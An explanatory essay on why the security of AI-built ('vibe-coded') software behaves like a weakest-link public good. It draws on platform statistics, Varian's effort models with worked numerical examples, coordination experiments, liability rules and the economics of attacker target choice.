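# The security of AI-built software as a weakest-link public good

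## AI-built software and why its security can be a public good

AI-built software is software written mostly by an AI system. The person requesting it may be an engineer who reads every line before using it, or a salesperson who has never read code and wants a better way to track clients. A few years ago, the salesperson would have needed a programmer, a budget and some months. Now they may need only an afternoon of typing requests in ordinary language to put a working application on the internet, where both customers and attackers can reach it.

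An application's security is a private matter if a failure would hurt only the person who built it. When a failure would also hurt others, security is closer to what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it. Everyone's safety may then depend on the least careful builder, on the combined care of all builders, or on the best effort that any one of them makes.

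Much of the concern is about vibe coding, which means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the AI's code with little or no review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, people now use it more loosely for almost any software made by conversing with an AI. The narrow sense is more useful when discussing security because it picks out the software that nobody has checked. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes vibe coding from AI-assisted programming by who is responsible for what. In AI-assisted programming, developers still design the program and review the code, whereas in vibe coding the AI also makes the larger decisions, often with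 no human review. These include which parts of the system trust each other and who may see which records.

### From a request to a running application

Lovable, whose platform builds web applications from conversation, publishes a tutorial on making a tool to manage clients, deals and invoices. The builder types a request, and an AI agent (a model that can carry out actions as well as produce text) writes both the pages that users see and the code behind them. The builder then describes the data the tool should store (names, emails, phone numbers, the value of each deal and the amount due on each invoice), and the agent creates the database tables to hold it. With further requests, the builder adds a login, contract uploads, a daily summary by email and online payments through the payment service Stripe. To connect Stripe, the platform prompts the builder for a secret key, a long password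 that lets one program act on an account in another.

By the end of the tutorial, someone who has written no code is running a system that holds other people's contact details, contracts and payment records. Privacy came up in the second step, when the builder asked for a login before the dashboard, just as they asked for any other feature. A builder who doesn't think to ask for a login is relying on the agent to add one unprompted.

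The builder never rents a server either, because Lovable hosts the application and supplies its database, login system and file storage, using open-source software from the database company Supabase. Agents like this can also install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that outsiders maintain. They run tests and feed the error messages back to the model until the program works. The result is a deployment, a running copy of a program that other people or machines can reach.

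Jha and colleagues sort these systems into six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the agent may do without permission. At level 0, the agent suggests the next few words of code and a person accepts or rejects them. At level 4, it plans, writes, tests and submits the work by itself, and a person approves only the outcome, which may be an application that is already live. Lovable's default permissions are close to level 4. Unless the builder changes them, the agent may alter the database, including its access policies, and configure the login system without asking each time.

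Five parties along this chain could make the application safer. The builder decides what data to collect and could pay for a security review, but is often poorly placed to judge whether one is needed. According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of people building on Lovable describe their own roles as non-technical. Jha and colleagues point out that such users may have trouble recognising a vulnerability in what they have made. The AI developer, which trains the model, can improve the code that all its users receive. The platform chooses the default settings and can inspect every application it hosts. Lovable runs automated checks on the database by default, though its documentation describes them as "Not a full audit". Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists automatic and scheduled security scanning among the company's recent additions.

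Component maintainers look after the packages and open-source systems that the software is built on. One repair can reach every program that uses the component, provided somebody installs it. The last group is customers, who may be patients typing in a phone number or firms buying a service. They can refuse to hand over their data, but they usually cannot see whether the software's code is any good.

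These roles can overlap. Lovable uses several models and further trains open-source ones, which makes it an AI developer as well as a platform. The party with the most to lose also often lacks the means to prevent the loss. In the client-management example, the builder chose to collect the data, and the platform could protect such data for thousands of builders with one change of settings, but the clients whose details are in the tables took no part in either decision.

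### How much software AI now builds

Deng and colleagues put Lovable at more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day "as of early 2026". The daily figure dates from November 2025, when Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, gave it at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*. In August 2026 Lovable counted more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024. By November 2026 the rate had reached 1.2 million new projects a week, or roughly 170,000 a day, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), who runs growth at the company. Monthly visits to applications built on the platform rose from over 900 million in August to more than a billion in November.

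The company reported these figures itself, and they count projects rather than deployments. Many projects are experiments that nobody else ever opens. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI agents. Of the 8,695 that were web applications, 984 (about 11%) had a publicly accessible deployment. If the same share held for Lovable's current output, its users would be deploying roughly 136,000 new publicly accessible applications a week. This is a rough guess because the sample excluded trivial projects, which probably raises the share, and included only code that its owners had published, which may well lower it, since a business has less reason to publish the code it runs on.

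Figures from elsewhere in the chain suggest a similar scale. Copplestone (2026), in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, puts Supabase's output at over one million new databases a week, and Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents create about 60% of the databases on its platform. (One shouldn't add these to Lovable's projects, since the two counts may overlap.)

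Many programmers store and share code on GitHub, where proposed changes to a program are called pull requests. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of these in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, or about 110 million that month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures don't measure how much AI-written code goes unread, because engineers may have reviewed many of the drafts carefully.

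### Who a weak deployment harms

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the software should not allow, like a hotel key card that also opens the room next door. A patch is a change that removes the fault. Phone updates often contain several patches, which take effect only after the owner accepts the update. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, as when one household lets its gutter clog and the water runs into the neighbours' cellar.

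Weak deployments produce externalities in at least two ways, the more obvious being the exposure of users' data. One application that Deng and colleagues examined, a healthcare provider's publicly accessible platform, exposed a large volume of customer information because it did not properly check users' permissions. The provider may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation. But its customers lose privacy that a later patch cannot restore, and they had no say in how the platform was built.

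The other way is for the deployment to become a route or a tool for attacks on somebody else, who may never have heard of the application. Deng and colleagues also found a command injection vulnerability, a fault that lets text typed by a visitor run on the server as an instruction. It would have given an attacker full control of the backend, the part of an application that runs out of users' sight. An attacker with that control can send fraudulent email that appears to come from a real business, use stored secret keys to get into other services, or join the machine to thousands of others in flooding an unrelated website with traffic.

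The same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside companies, when an application that one employee built becomes a way into systems that everyone uses. Security staff call software that employees adopt or build without approval "shadow IT". In an interview reported by Knight, Kris Talajic, a head of sales at Supabase, said, citing IBM research, that the share of cyberattacks coming through shadow IT had doubled in a year to more than 40%. This is reasonable evidence that attackers use this route, but weaker evidence of how often they do so through AI-built applications, because shadow IT includes many other kinds of software and Talajic's company sells a remedy.

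Suppose a freelancer builds a stock list for her own workshop. It holds no one else's data and no keys to other services, and its one vulnerability lets a stranger delete entries but do nothing else. If that happens, she loses a weekend retyping them and nobody else loses anything. The vulnerability creates no externality, so there is no obvious reason for anyone to interfere with how much care she takes.

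Security is a public good only when the members of a group share the same protection, so an externality alone is not enough. The healthcare provider's carelessness hurts its customers, but they would be no safer if a rival provider secured its own platform perfectly. A street lamp is a typical public good. It lights the way home for residents whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has some reason to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems. He argued that when a system's reliability depends on the effort of many people, reliability is a public good, and people left to themselves may put in too little effort to maintain it.

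### Three ways in which efforts combine

How much one person's neglect harms the group depends on how individual efforts combine into a shared result. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways this can happen, and Varian illustrates them with the defence of a walled city.

Suppose the wall varies in height because each family built its own stretch, and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. This is the weakest-link rule: everyone's security equals the lowest effort made by anyone. A family that raises its stretch from four metres to six gains no security if the neighbours' stretch is two metres high. A company network may work the same way if breaking into any one application on it opens up all the rest. A person's privacy may too, since someone who has given the same phone number to thirty applications loses control of it as soon as the most careless one leaks it.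 Under this rule, security depends on the floor, which is the security level of the least-secured deployments.

Under the total-effort rule, everyone's security depends instead on the sum or average of all efforts. If the city wall worked this way, a stone would count the same whoever laid it, and one idle family would weaken the city only a little. Floods of traffic from hijacked machines seem to fit this rule, since each insecure machine adds to the flood and securing it removes its share.

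The last city has several walls, and only the highest one matters. Under this best-shot rule, everyone's security equals the highest effort made by anyone, so work on the other walls is wasted. Finding a fault in a widely shared component plausibly fits this rule, because once one capable person has found it and written the patch, nobody else needs to repeat the work. But every owner has to install the patch separately. Varian remarks that many systems mix the three cases, and a shared component seems to be one of these systems.

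The best way to improve security depends on which rule applies. If security follows the weakest link, money spent on builders who are already careful achieves nothing, and only helping or compelling the least careful makes a difference. If it follows the best shot, funding one good team is enough, and the least careful can be left alone. Varian works out how much effort people will choose to make under each rule. Another rule, not among Hirshleifer's three, is the weakest-target rule, under which attackers strike only the least protected and the rest go unharmed.

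Which rule applies to a piece of AI-built software depends on what a faulty application holds, what it connects to and which deployments attackers look for. These differ greatly between a clinic's database, a package inside thousands of programs and a hijacked camera, so any proposed rule has to be tested against the case it is meant to describe. Counting vulnerabilities isn't enough to identify the rule. Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications they audited, but that figure is consistent with any of these rules. It would also be consistent with every application belonging to a freelancer who risks only their own stock list.

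## The weakest-link model: effort, numbers and liability

Take the company network where a break-in at any one application opens up the rest, and suppose a different employee built each application. Each employee decides separately how much work to put into security. In the terms of Varian's model, builder i values a secure network at v_i and pays c_i for each unit of effort. The network stays secure with probability P(min x), where min x is the lowest effort that anyone makes. If x_i is the builder's own effort, then on average the builder comes away with

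P(min x) × v_i − c_i × x_i

Varian assumes that P rises with effort, but ever more slowly, as when a reviewer finds the glaring faults in the first hour of checking and very little in the tenth. Attackers enter the model only through P, so it can't describe an attacker who chooses among targets.

### Why the least motivated builder sets the limit

A builder alone on the network would add effort until the cost of another unit equalled its benefit, which happens where v_i × P′(x) = c_i. Here P′(x) is the rate at which the chance of success rises with effort. This solo level depends only on the ratio of v_i to c_i. It is low for builders with high security costs, perhaps because they can't read code and must hire someone who can, and it can be just as low for those with low costs but little to lose, perhaps because the records that would leak belong to their customers.

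When builders share a network, none of them gains from effort above the lowest effort among the others. Each builder therefore matches that lowest effort if it is below their own solo level, and otherwise stops at their solo level. Any equal level of effort, from zero up to the lowest solo level in the group, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no builder gains by changing only their own effort. A builder who did less would lower the minimum and lose more than they saved, while one who did more would get no benefit from the extra effort. There is no equilibrium above the lowest solo level, because the builder with that solo level would cut back and the others would follow.

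Varian concludes that the agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines how reliable the system is. Strictly, that agent determines only the highest level the group can reach, and the group may settle anywhere below it. Varian thinks it natural to expect the highest equilibrium because everyone prefers it. He also shows that it is the only equilibrium if agents move in turn and each can see what the earlier ones did, since nobody then has to guess whether the others will match their effort. Software builders rarely have that assurance, because it is hard to tell from outside how much care went into an application.

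If all the builders have the same benefit and cost, the best equilibrium is also the social optimum, the outcome with the largest total of benefits minus costs. When each of n builders adds a unit of effort, the total benefit and the total cost are both n times a single builder's, so the same level of effort is best for the group and for each builder. Nobody can free ride under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who slackens lowers their own security too. Under the total-effort rule people can free ride, and a group of identical builders falls further short of its optimum as it grows. When a weakest-link group does badly, it is because its members would choose different levels of effort or don't trust one another to choose a high one.

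### Ten builders, one with high costs

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much one unusual member can matter. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) be the chance of success with x units of effort, so one unit gives 63% and two give 86%. Ten builders each value success at 100. Nine have a cost of 5 per unit of effort, and the tenth has a cost of 50.

For this P, the solo level is where 100e^(−x) = c. A low-cost builder would choose an effort of 3.00 and have a 95% chance of success. The high-cost builder would choose 0.69 and have a 50% chance, so the group's best equilibrium is an effort of 0.69 with a 50% chance of success. If the nine low-cost builders raised their effort to 3.00 while the high-cost builder stayed at 0.69, each of the nine would spend another 11.5 and the chance of success would still be 50%.

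The socially optimal effort x satisfies 1,000e^(−x) = 95, where 1,000 is the sum of everyone's benefits and 95 is the sum of their unit costs. This gives an effort of 2.35 and a 90.5% chance of success.

| Outcome | Effort | Chance of success | Each low-cost builder gets | High-cost builder gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 0.69 | 50% | 46.5 | 15.3 | 434 |
| Social optimum | 2.35 | 90.5% | 78.7 | −27.2 | 681 |
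| High-cost builder's unit cost cut to 5 | 3.00 | 95% | 80.0 | 80.0 | 800 |
| High-cost builder leaves | 3.00 | 95% | 80.0 | 0 | 720 |

Moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum lowers the high-cost builder's payoff by about 42.5 and raises each of the others' by about 32.2. The group gains a great deal, but the high-cost builder, who has to do the extra work, would refuse.

Cutting the high-cost builder's unit cost to 5 works even better and leaves nobody worse off. A safer default or an automatic check might do this for someone who can't review code. The cut would be worth 366 to the group, so almost any tool that achieved it would be worth its cost. Halving the unit cost for the other nine builders would save each of them 1.7 but would not change the network's security.

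The same ten people would not have this problem under the total-effort rule. One low-cost builder would do all the work and reach 95%, compared with an optimum of 99.5%. The high-cost builder would not affect either figure.

Varian finds that when costs differ, adding agents makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone very good at the work and someone very bad at it. Suppose each builder has a 5% chance of having a unit cost of 50 and otherwise has a unit cost of 5. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, a lone builder succeeds 93% of the time on average, a group of ten 77%, and a group of a hundred just over 50%. The social optimum averages 93% at every size. App-building platforms may widen this gap between the equilibrium and the optimum, since they bring in many people for whom making software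 has become easy but securing it has not.

### Liability when everyone's care matters

One way to close the gap is strict liability, under which the responsible party pays for the harm when the system fails, however careful it was. Varian shows that this can work under the total-effort rule if the party that pays is the least-cost avoider, the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then takes the optimal amount of care. The others take none because they know they will be fully compensated, but the optimum requires none from them.

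Under the weakest-link rule, the optimum requires care from everyone. A fully compensated builder gets v_i whether the network holds or fails, minus the cost of any effort, and so does best by making none. Suppose the high-cost builder in the example had to compensate the other nine. Each of them would receive 100 either way and stop taking care. The minimum effort would fall to zero and the network would certainly fail. The high-cost builder would owe 900 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to take care either.

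Varian's answer is a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its care fell below a set standard, called due care. He sets the standard at the social optimum and works with two agents. Suppose agent 2 meets the standard. If agent 1 falls short and the system fails, agent 1 must pay agent 2's loss, so below the standard agent 1 expects

v_1 × P(x_1) − v_2 × (1 − P(x_1)) − c_1 × x_1

Varian's paper has a plus sign in front of v_2, which would pay agent 1 for causing the failure. This is a slip, because the derivative he then uses, (v_1 + v_2)P′(x_1) − c_1, comes from the formula with a minus sign. At the optimum, (v_1 + v_2)P′ equals c_1 + c_2, so the derivative equals c_2, which is positive. Below the optimum, P′ is larger, so the derivative is too. Agent 1 therefore gains from any extra effort up to the standard, but not beyond it. The same holds for agent 2, so both meeting the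 standard is an equilibrium. Neither can count on compensation, because the other owes nothing after taking due care.

Varian admits in a footnote that many other equilibria remain, but adds that a legal standard gives people a focal point, an obvious level of effort to expect from each other. The rule may therefore help with mistrust as well as with differing costs.

The due-care standard does less for the high-cost builder. Meeting the standard of 2.35 leaves that builder with a net loss of 27.2. Falling just short would be worse, since a 9.5% chance of owing 900 adds an expected bill of about 85. But the builder can take the application down at no cost, an option missing from Varian's model because its set of agents is fixed. A due-care standard may therefore raise the minimum effort by driving the weakest builder out rather than by making them more careful.

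In this example, the total is higher when the tenth builder leaves and the other nine reach 95% than when all ten stay and meet the standard. But the total leaves out the users of the tenth builder's application, who may have valued it far more than the builder did. A court would also need to know everyone's costs to find the right standard. If it treated the nine as typical and set due care at 3.00, the tenth builder would lose 54.8 by complying, twice as much as before.

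### What groups do in the laboratory

Economists can test Varian's expectation that groups will find their best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7 as their effort. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents. The students couldn't talk to one another, and after each round they normally learned only the minimum. Since they all had the same costs, their only reason to choose less than 7 was doubt about what the others would choose.

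*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first choices in the large groups varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort, 1. They seem to have understood the game, because 84% chose 7 at once when the experimenters made effort free. When the cost returned, 84% were down at 1 within five rounds. Among pairs who kept the same partner, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds.

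*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined these results with those of four other studies of the same kind of game. The shares below are for the lowest number chosen in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 (best) | Minimum of 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
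| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters in practice, though in theory it shouldn't when everyone's costs are the same, because a high choice is worthwhile only if every other player makes one too. With the payoffs above, 7 is better than 1 when the chance that all the others choose 7 is more than 50%. A player who is 95% sure that each of the others will choose 7 should choose 7 with one partner but 1 with fifteen, because the chance that all fifteen choose 7 is only 46%.

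The cost of effort also affects these expectations. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which paired players each chose an effort level from 110 to 170. When each unit of effort cost a tenth of what a one-unit rise in the minimum was worth, players settled on 170. When it cost nine tenths, they chose 110 about half the time, even though the equilibria are the same in both versions. Cheaper security might therefore both raise the best level a real group can reach and make its members more likely to believe that the others will reach it.

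A group whose effort has collapsed can recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) let effort fall in groups of four under a low bonus for joint effort, then raised the bonus for 48 of the groups. Ten rounds later, 33 of the 48 had a higher minimum effort. Small raises worked as well as large ones, and when the experimenters returned the bonus to its original level, effort fell but stayed above where it had started. Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to increase effort at the same time. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but the players could see all four efforts after each round. In a companion experiment, far fewer groups recovered when players saw only the minimum, which is usually closer to what people who share a network can see.

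The ten-builder example depends on unequal costs. *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs* (Brandts, Cooper and Fatas, 2006) tested the effect of such costs with 80 groups of four. At first the bonus was too small to repay the effort of at least one member in every unequal group, and by the tenth round the minimum effort was zero in all 61 of these groups. It was also zero in 16 of the 19 groups with equal costs, so inequality was not the only cause. The experimenters then raised the bonus above everyone's cost. In groups with one high-cost member, the other three tended to increase their effort, but the fourth didn't follow, which led them to reduce it again. The difference between these groups and the equal ones was modest, and it had largely disappeared after a pause ten rounds later. This was a milder test than the ten-builder example, because after the raise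 even the high-cost member stood to gain from full effort, whereas the tenth builder would lose by it.

Weber started with pairs and added people, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. Five groups that began with twelve members all fell to a minimum of 1. In nine of the groups that grew, newcomers could see the earlier results. Three of these nine stayed at 7 all the way to twelve members, and another three had dropped to 1 by then. In the three groups where newcomers couldn't see the earlier results, the minimum fell to 1. AI-built software looks more like these last three groups, since new builders have no common record to look at.

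In *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let players choose whom to interact with. Careful players shut out careless ones in the early rounds, the careless ones learned to do better, and total earnings were 40 to 60% higher than when players couldn't choose. A company can do something similar by disconnecting an application from its network, but customers have no similar option once their phone numbers are in thirty databases.

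The players in these experiments all knew the rules and had only one way to protect themselves. A small pilot by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, came closer to real security decisions. Players could spend money on protection, which worked only as well as the weakest player's, or on self-insurance such as backups, which reduced their own losses whatever the others did. The researchers explained both options but did not tell players that protection depended on the weakest player, or how many others were playing. None of the three games, two with two players and one with three, settled into a predicted equilibrium in 150 rounds, though two people in the three-player game drifted towards insuring themselves and neglecting protection.

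Seven players are too few to establish much, but real builders also have the option of limiting their own losses, and it makes the weakest-link problem worse. A builder with good backups has less to lose from a break-in and so less reason to prevent one, but the backups don't help customers whose records leak.

### Paying the weakest builder to do more

In the ten-builder example, the nine gain a total of 290 from the social optimum and the tenth loses 42.5. If each of the nine paid the tenth 5, everyone would come out ahead. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) describes a general scheme of this kind. Participants propose effort levels and prices for the whole group, and each ends up paying the others in proportion to how much it values their efforts. The payments sum to zero and everyone chooses the optimal effort, as long as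 everyone takes part.

People may not want to take part in a tax scheme, because those who stay out still benefit from the security that the others provide. For this reason, no tax scheme can guarantee optimal effort, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit all at once in every security game, as Naghizadeh and Liu prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015).

Suppose that one low-cost builder in the example leaves the scheme but stays on the network, and the other nine do whatever is best for them. They would aim for an effort of 2.30 instead of 2.35, and the chance of success would fall from 90.5% to 90%. The one who left would match their effort, pay nothing, and be worse off by only 0.24. So 0.24 is the most that any low-cost builder would pay to belong, and the nine together would raise about 2.2 of the 42.5 they need. Ordinary free riding returns because any builder can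 leave others to pay for somebody else's effort, even though the weakest-link rule prevents free riding on effort itself.

A threat to cancel the whole scheme if anyone left would make the scheme depend on every member's payment. But the threat isn't credible, because the eight remaining low-cost builders would carry on: they could still pay the high-cost builder about 5 each and gain about 32 each in return.

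Naghizadeh and Liu's own weakest-link example fails for a different reason. All their users have the same cost, and the exact minimum is replaced by a smooth approximation that gets closer as a parameter ρ rises. Every scheme runs a deficit once there are more than e^ρ × 2^(1−ρ) users, which happens at three users when ρ is 1, ten when it is 5 and 44 when it is 10. At or below the threshold, a scheme like their earlier one balances its budget and people join it willingly. The threshold grows without limit as the approximation approaches the true minimum, which fits Varian's finding that identical agents need no payments. Under an exact weakest-link rule, then, their example gives little reason to doubt voluntary schemes for groups of similar builders. The doubt comes from groups like the earlier group of ten, where one member's costs are far above the rest.

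The theorem also rules out only a scheme that is guaranteed to work in every case. A designer who knows a particular group may still find a scheme that works for it, and someone who controls access to the network doesn't need participation to be voluntary. For example, an employer can charge every department for securing the least secure application, and a platform can include the cost in the subscription that all its builders pay.

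## Which deployments attackers choose, and how AI changes the choice

Varian's model leaves out the attacker's choice of target, but real attackers compare deployments and leave most of them alone. How they choose determines whether one builder's neglect of security raises or lowers the risk to other builders.

In *Secure or Insure?* (2008), Grossklags, Christin and Chuang cover both possibilities with one payoff formula. On average, player i ends up with

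M − p × L × (1 − s_i) × (1 − H) − b × e_i − c × s_i

Each player starts with an endowment M, faces an attack with probability p, and loses L in a breach. Players can buy protection, e_i, and self-insurance such as backups, s_i, each at a level from 0 to 1. Full protection costs b, and full self-insurance costs c. H, also from 0 to 1, is the protection the player actually gets, and only H depends on what the other players do.

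H is the lowest effort under the weakest-link rule, the average under the total-effort rule and the highest under the best-shot rule. Grossklags and colleagues add a weakest-target rule, under which H is 0 for the players with the lowest effort, so an attack on them always succeeds, and 1 for everyone else. In a version "with mitigation", H for the lowest-effort players equals their own effort, so their protection may still stop the attack. (The paper defines H there as 1 − e_i, a misprint, since the payoff formula that follows uses e_i.) The weakest-target rule fits attackers who want any machines they can easily get, for instance to send spam, and don't care whose they are.

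### Three deployments and one improvement

Suppose three deployments have protection of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Nobody has self-insurance, an attack is certain, and a breach costs each victim 100. Someone can afford to raise one deployment's protection by 0.2.

| Rule | Total expected loss at the start | Reduction if the weakest goes from 0.2 to 0.4 | Reduction if one of the others goes from 0.5 to 0.7 |
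|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Total effort | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| Weakest target, with mitigation | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Weakest target, without mitigation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 150 | 0 | 60 |

Under the weakest-link rule, all three builders start with an H of 0.2 and expect to lose 80 each. Raising the weakest deployment to 0.4 saves each of them 20, so the two careful builders have a reason to help pay for it. Under the weakest-target rule with mitigation, the weakest deployment is again the one to improve, but its builder gets the whole saving of 20. The other two builders were never in danger, so they have no reason to contribute.

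The other two builders may even prefer the weakest to stay careless. If the weakest improved from 0.2 to 0.6, its expected loss would fall from 80 to zero, because the attacker would turn to the other two, now tied for lowest at 0.5. Each of them would expect to lose 50, so the total would rise from 80 to 100. This assumes the attacker strikes every builder tied for last place. If the attacker had time for only one, the total would fall to 50, but a builder who was previously safe would still bear that loss.

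### Why players in the weakest-target game overspend

Grossklags and colleagues find that players in the weakest-target game usually spend more on protection than is best for the group, but nearly always spend too little under the total-effort and best-shot rules. The difference arises because much of the spending in the weakest-target game only determines who the victim is.

Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* that no set of fixed choices is stable in the version of the game without mitigation. If nobody spends anything on protection, any player can avoid the attack by spending a little. If everyone spends the same positive amount, the attacker hits them all, and each would do better to save the money. If the amounts differ, a player spending more than the lowest amount can cut back slightly and still be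 safe. An equilibrium can exist only if players choose at random, so that others can't predict what they will spend.

Suppose three builders would each lose 100 if attacked, perfect protection costs at least 100, and self-insurance is too expensive. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100 on protection, with an average of 67. A builder who spent nothing would certainly be the victim and lose 100. Every amount a builder might choose must have the same expected cost, so each builder's protection and losses together cost 100 on average. The three spend an average of 200 in total on protection, and one of them still loses 100.

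A planner could cut the total from 300 to just over 100 by leaving one builder unprotected and having the other two spend a token amount. Johnson and colleagues call the unprotected builder the "sacrificial lamb". A honeypot, a decoy system built only to attract attackers, could fill this role at little cost.

Self-insurance at a price of 30 would reduce each builder's average cost to 30. Each of the three would then self-insure and spend nothing on protection 45% of the time. In a group of thirty, each would do so only 4% of the time, because a larger group is more likely to include someone weaker.

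Where mitigation works, builders may all buy full protection, but this can be wasteful. If full protection costs 20 per builder and self-insurance costs 30, three builders will spend 60 on protection, although leaving one of them as the target and insuring that builder would cost only 30. Protecting everyone is better only when it costs less in total than insuring one builder.

The planner's solution is hard to recommend for AI-built software because it counts only the players' own losses. If the sacrificial lamb is a clinic's booking system, its patients bear the harm. Something similar can happen without a planner when builders have different amounts at stake. Suppose one builder would lose 100 and another 20, perfect protection costs each 100, and neither can insure cheaply. By Johnson and colleagues' formulas, the builder with less to lose makes no effort 80% of the time and is the victim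 90% of the time. That would be tolerable only if the builder's loss of 20 were the only harm.

All of these amounts fall as the probability of attack falls. If an attack were 1% likely instead of certain, the three builders would spend an average of 0.67 each instead of 67. The game takes this probability as given, so predicting what real firms will do requires knowing how likely an attack is.

### Attacks have to pay on average

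Florêncio and Herley observe in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year, which would be strange if everyone's security were as low as the weakest link. They explain this by arguing that someone who attacks many people at once faces a "sum-of-effort" defence (the total-effort rule). A trick that works on one careless person may cost more to try on a million people than it brings in, so many insecure habits lead to no harm.

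Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting those that fail, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. The condition applies only to attackers who want money, but most do. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, financial motives played a part in 78% of breaches in education, 87% in manufacturing and 99% in healthcare.

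Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a deployment costs $2 and that one attempt in 500 brings in $600. The average gain is $1.20, so the attacker loses $0.80 per attempt and gives up. The one deployment in 500 with the fault that the attack exploits is then safe, although its builder did nothing to protect it. If the cost drops to $0.50, the same attack earns $0.70 per attempt, and every deployment with that fault is in danger, although none has become less secure.

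Suppose a platform corrects a default setting and removes the fault from three quarters of the vulnerable deployments. One attempt in 2,000 then succeeds, the average gain is 0.30, and the attack is no longer profitable even at the lower cost. The remaining quarter still have the fault, but they are safe too because the platform repaired the others. This protection is a public good, and it doesn't depend on reaching the least careful builder. But it fits the total-effort rule only loosely, because builders who never had the fault were already safe, and a repair that leaves the attack profitable doesn't protect anyone else.

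Attackers' choices also depend on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with bulk email. In a targeted attack, each victim takes separate work, so the cost doubles too. Scalable attacks are the ones everybody sees, but they are a minority of attack types. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs richer victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that the victims' wealth must be visible from outside and concentrated in few hands.

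Finding such victims is harder than it sounds. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, Herley calculates that the attacker must find some outward sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. For comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. The difficulty grows as good targets become rarer. A sign that identifies a good target with 90% certainty when one in 100 is good will be right only about 0.9% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09%, from an approximation that breaks down at probabilities as high as 90%.)

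Because attackers can't tell targets apart perfectly, most people worth attacking escape. But when vulnerable deployments become more common, attackers have more of them to find and can profitably attack a larger share of them. Each careless builder who joins a platform may then slightly increase the danger to the other careless builders, even if their applications aren't connected.

### Firms that were safe because attacking them did not pay

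Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept this account of the past but argue that AI is making it out of date. They focus on "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, understaff security and are slow to install patches. Until now, many of these firms could reasonably assume that nobody would bother to attack them. Skilled attackers were scarce, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills, and the risk of prosecution deterred some of them.

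Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by doing work that a person used to have to do for each attack, and by letting people with little training attempt attacks. They also think it will remove the personal habits and reused code that investigators use to recognise an attacker. All of this lowers C in Herley's condition, so their argument applies that inequality more than it refutes Florêncio and Herley. It assumes that attackers can get capable models to do this work. The effect also depends on which costs fall. Herley regards turning access into money as the hardest part of the business, since banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, and a tool that only makes breaking in cheaper doesn't lower that cost. Murphy and Stone reply in part that AI can pick out the most valuable stolen data.

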